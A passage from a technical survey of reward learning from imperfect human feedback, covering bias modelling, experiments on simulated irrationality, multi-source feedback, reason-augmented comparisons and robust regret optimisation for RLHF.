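Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot give a learner the normative assumptions it needs, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They note that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

The fairly weak assumption that people take the best action more often than any other rules out the mirror image and ensures that the Boltzmann-rational model finds the right optimal policies. But the assumption fails when people usually get something wrong, which is when a learned model of their biases would be most useful.

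One approach is to give the learner a list of known biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using Bayesian inference to estimate both a person's biases and their preferences. If someone buys a gym membership and then goes home, such a learner can allow that they may be either a naive hyperbolic discounter who wants to get fit or someone who simply likes having a membership. Both kinds of people would behave this way, so if the prior odds favour the first by six to one, they stay at six to one until the learner observes a choice that the two would make differently. The learner can still mistake a bias that isn't on the list for a preference.

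In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid listing biases in advance. They replaced the behavioural model with a neural network that learns how the person plans from their behaviour across many tasks. Different combinations of reward and planning can explain the same behaviour, so the learner needs a further assumption to choose between them. It can train the network on tasks where it already knows the reward, or start with a network that plans almost rationally and let it adapt to the person.

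Known rewards can rule out the mirror image. If we know that Alice wants to win at chess, and she plays winning moves, she is not anti-rational at chess. We can apply this to her deadlines only if we also assume that she plans the same way there. Starting with a nearly rational model of the person avoids the need for known rewards, but makes the learner more likely to mistake a large bias for an unusual preference.

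*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the improvement over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited for Shah and colleagues, who attributed this to their neural network planning less reliably than an exact calculation. That leaves open how much a learner could gain from a correct model of the person.

### What is a correct model worth?

Chan and colleagues studied this question with simulated people. They started from the equation for the optimal value of a state:

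V(s) = maxₐ E[ R(s, a, S') + γ V(S') ]

They produced eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Change | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of the next states | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are, or less | Misjudging one's control over events |
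| Probabilities of the next states | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Losses and gains have different weights, and large amounts count less than proportionally | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | The most intense moment counts most | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Weight of the future | A lower γ, a short planning horizon, or hyperbolic discounting | Three kinds of short-sightedness |

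In the main experiment, the simulated people acted in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. The reward depended on three numbers, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of 4.2.

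When the learner had an exact model of the person's irrationality, it often learned more than from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps of data, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion had this effect at some strength. Fairly strong optimism was the most informative.

Irrationality can make rewards easier to infer, because rational people with different rewards often do the same thing. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Inferring the reward function from the seven-step driver's behaviour gave a log loss of 1.38, barely better than the 1.39 of a blind guess, compared with 0.82 for five steps and 0.69 for three.

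The benefit for decisions was smaller. Chan and colleagues also estimated a single reward function and optimised it. On their normalised scale, the return was 0.86 when the learner had watched the driver with the longest horizon, and 0.98 and 0.94 for horizons of five and three steps. Log loss counts every difference between reward functions, including those that do not affect any decision. One of their theorems describes environments with one state and two actions in which a rational person reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person reveals it completely. But if a rational person acts the same way there whatever the reward, all the possible reward functions must favour the same action. They therefore rank policies in the same order, and the Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour adds only how strong the preference is.

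A wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the person's irrationality did. When the learner assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its log loss rose by much more than it varied between types of irrationality, and it could do worse than a learner that ignored the data. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

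Part of this damage comes from log loss's heavy penalty for overconfidence. A learner that gives the truth a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a log loss of 9.2, more than twice that of a blind guess. The result shows that the learner was confidently wrong, but it doesn't show how much a person would lose by following its advice.

An approximate model often beat the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, the learner needed to know only the kind of irrationality, not its exact strength. It also did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. This does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, because the 64 reward functions did not include the huge, nearly balanced rewards used in their proof.

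Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot had an accurate model of their short-sighted behaviour, and the researchers did not test the idea on people in this study.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

If no single model of the person is reliable, a learner can use several kinds of feedback, since the errors in one may not affect the others. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. Each kind has its own behavioural model, but all of them depend on the same reward function. For example, the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a supervisor becomes more likely to stop the machine as its mistakes add up. A neural network estimates the reward for each action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and is trained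 to find rewards that make all the feedback likely at once.

To test how well this method tolerates errors, Baur and colleagues corrupted the simulated feedback without changing the learner's model of it. They made comparisons and demonstrations almost random, added noise to the ratings, and made the supervisor much slower to stop the machine than the model assumed. The table gives average results over ten runs in a small grid. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward.

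| Corrupted feedback | Score using only that kind, before and after corruption | Score using all four kinds, after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59, 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80, 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41, 30 | 100 |
| Stop signals | 84, 29 | 100 |
| All four | – | 43 |

The learner that used all four kinds of feedback scored 100 when none was corrupted. It therefore kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted, but lost more than half when the demonstrations were. The averages are imprecise, with standard errors of up to about 15 points, but two other grids showed the same pattern.

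The weakness is striking because the learner received only one demonstration in these grids, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. A likely reason is that it assumed a very careful demonstrator (β = 10) when the true value was 0.1. Such a demonstrator would hardly ever make a serious mistake, so the learner treats every aimless step as strong evidence about the reward. The assumed noise levels determine the weight of each kind of feedback, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. Baur and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it made the learner rely on a noise level that was badly wrong here.

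A learner can also score highly without finding the true reward. In the grid above, the learner scored 100 with all four kinds of uncorrupted feedback, but the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards was still 0.48. The learned reward was good enough for the task, but it might not be in a different environment.

All the corruptions in this experiment were noise or wrong settings, and most affected one source at a time. A bias can instead distort every source in the same way. Someone who underestimates the danger of walking along a cliff edge will demonstrate routes along the edge, prefer them in comparisons, rate them highly and let the machine follow them. Each kind of feedback then follows its assumed model perfectly, except that it reflects a distorted reward t(R\*) instead of R\*. Because the sources agree, adding more of them only makes the learner more confident in the distorted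 reward.

### Asking people for their reasons

A learner can also ask people why they prefer one option to another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is red in every training example, the comparisons fit a preference for large cubes and a preference for red ones equally well.

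Suppose the learner scores a cube by adding a weight for being large to a weight for being red. Comparing a large red cube with a small blue one reveals only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 2, the weights could be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). If the colours are swapped, the large cube's advantage is 2, 0 or −2, so a learner that settled on (0, 2) picks the wrong cube. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Even if the learner's model of the person is correct, the data leave the reward ambiguous.

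In the method of Hwang and colleagues, the person adds a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a neural network represents the robot's behaviour by another vector, φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + φ_rest

Training then requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the strict version of the method, the remaining part must contribute the same reward to both options. In a looser version, its contribution can differ between the options but should matter less than the stated reason. In the example with two weights, the strict version leaves only (2, 0).

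Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated robot tasks, then swapped the colours and tested how often each model gave the right behaviour the higher reward. On the picking task, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right 54% of the time. A model that learned two tasks together but ignored the reasons given with the comparisons was right 60% of the time, and one that used the reasons only as an extra prediction target reached 62%. The strict version of the new method reached 82%, and 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. When the models learned four tasks together, however, the simpler way of using reasons did better on one of them, by 91% to 86%.

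The method also helped when the learner used images instead of a list of measurements. After the colour swap, the ordinary model chose correctly on the picking task only 17% of the time, so it was mostly relying on colour. The strict version chose correctly 71% of the time when it learned two tasks and 96% when it learned four.

These results depend on the reasons being true. The researchers generated the reasons automatically, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be unreliable or expensive to collect. People do not always know why they prefer something. A rater who is impressed by long answers may sincerely explain that the long answer is "more thorough". That reason would support the bias, and the learner would look for features of thoroughness that the rater associates with length. Reasons can help the learner distinguish between features that happened to occur together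 in the data, but they do not correct a person's mistaken judgement about which feature is valuable.

### Optimising against a set of plausible rewards

The remaining option is to accept that the learned reward is wrong and choose a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function close to it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models. For each prompt, they consider every set of scores whose total absolute difference from the learned scores is at most δ. A policy's regret under a set of scores is the gap between it and the best policy under those scores. They look for the policy whose largest regret across all these sets is smallest.

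Let r_i be the learned score of answer i and π_i the probability of giving it. The worst regret of a policy is

δ + maxᵢ (r_i − δπ_i) − Σᵢ π_i r_i

The most harmful error adds δ to the score of a single answer that already has a high score but that the policy rarely gives. The best policy therefore spreads its probability among the answers that could plausibly have the highest score.

Suppose three answers have learned scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, and δ is 1. A policy that always gives the first answer could lose 0.9, because the second might really be worth 2.9. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the first answer 55% of the time and the second 45%, which reduces that regret to about 0.5. It never gives the third answer, since adding 1 to that answer's score would still not make it the best.

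Older robust methods maximise the worst-case value instead of minimising the worst-case regret, which can make them too cautious. With δ = 4 in the same example, maximising the worst-case value leads the policy to give each answer a third of the time, because the most harmful error lowers the score of whichever answer is most common. Minimising the worst-case regret leads it to give the three answers 51%, 48% and 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank all answers correctly, minimising worst-case regret always achieves a true value at least as high as maximising worst-case value does. In that case, however, always giving the top-ranked answer would be better still.

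A language model has far too many possible answers for this policy to be calculated directly. Wang and colleagues approximate it by adding a bonus to the learned scores during training. The bonus favours answers that score well but that the model rarely gives. They also let δ grow as the model moves away from its starting point, since the learned scores are likely to be less accurate further away.

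They tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. One reward model supplied the scores for training, and a second, which agreed with it on 85.7% of comparisons, acted as the judge. The largest improvement in the judge's score during training, averaged over five runs, was 1.43 with the new method, 1.27 with GRPO (a standard training method without the bonus), and 0.79 with the version that maximises worst-case value.

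These figures are the peaks of each training run, and finding the peak requires a way to judge the answers. This experiment used another learned reward model, so the results do not show how much people would prefer the answers. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set of plausible ones. Wang and colleagues choose the initial size of the set by measuring how far the training scores are from those of a stronger reward model. If both reward models were trained on ratings from people who overvalue length, their scores for long answers will be similar, and the set may be too small to include the true reward.

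A larger δ would cover larger errors, but as δ increases, the best policy gets closer to giving every possible answer equally often, much like the assistant that had to toss a coin because it could not tell R from −R.
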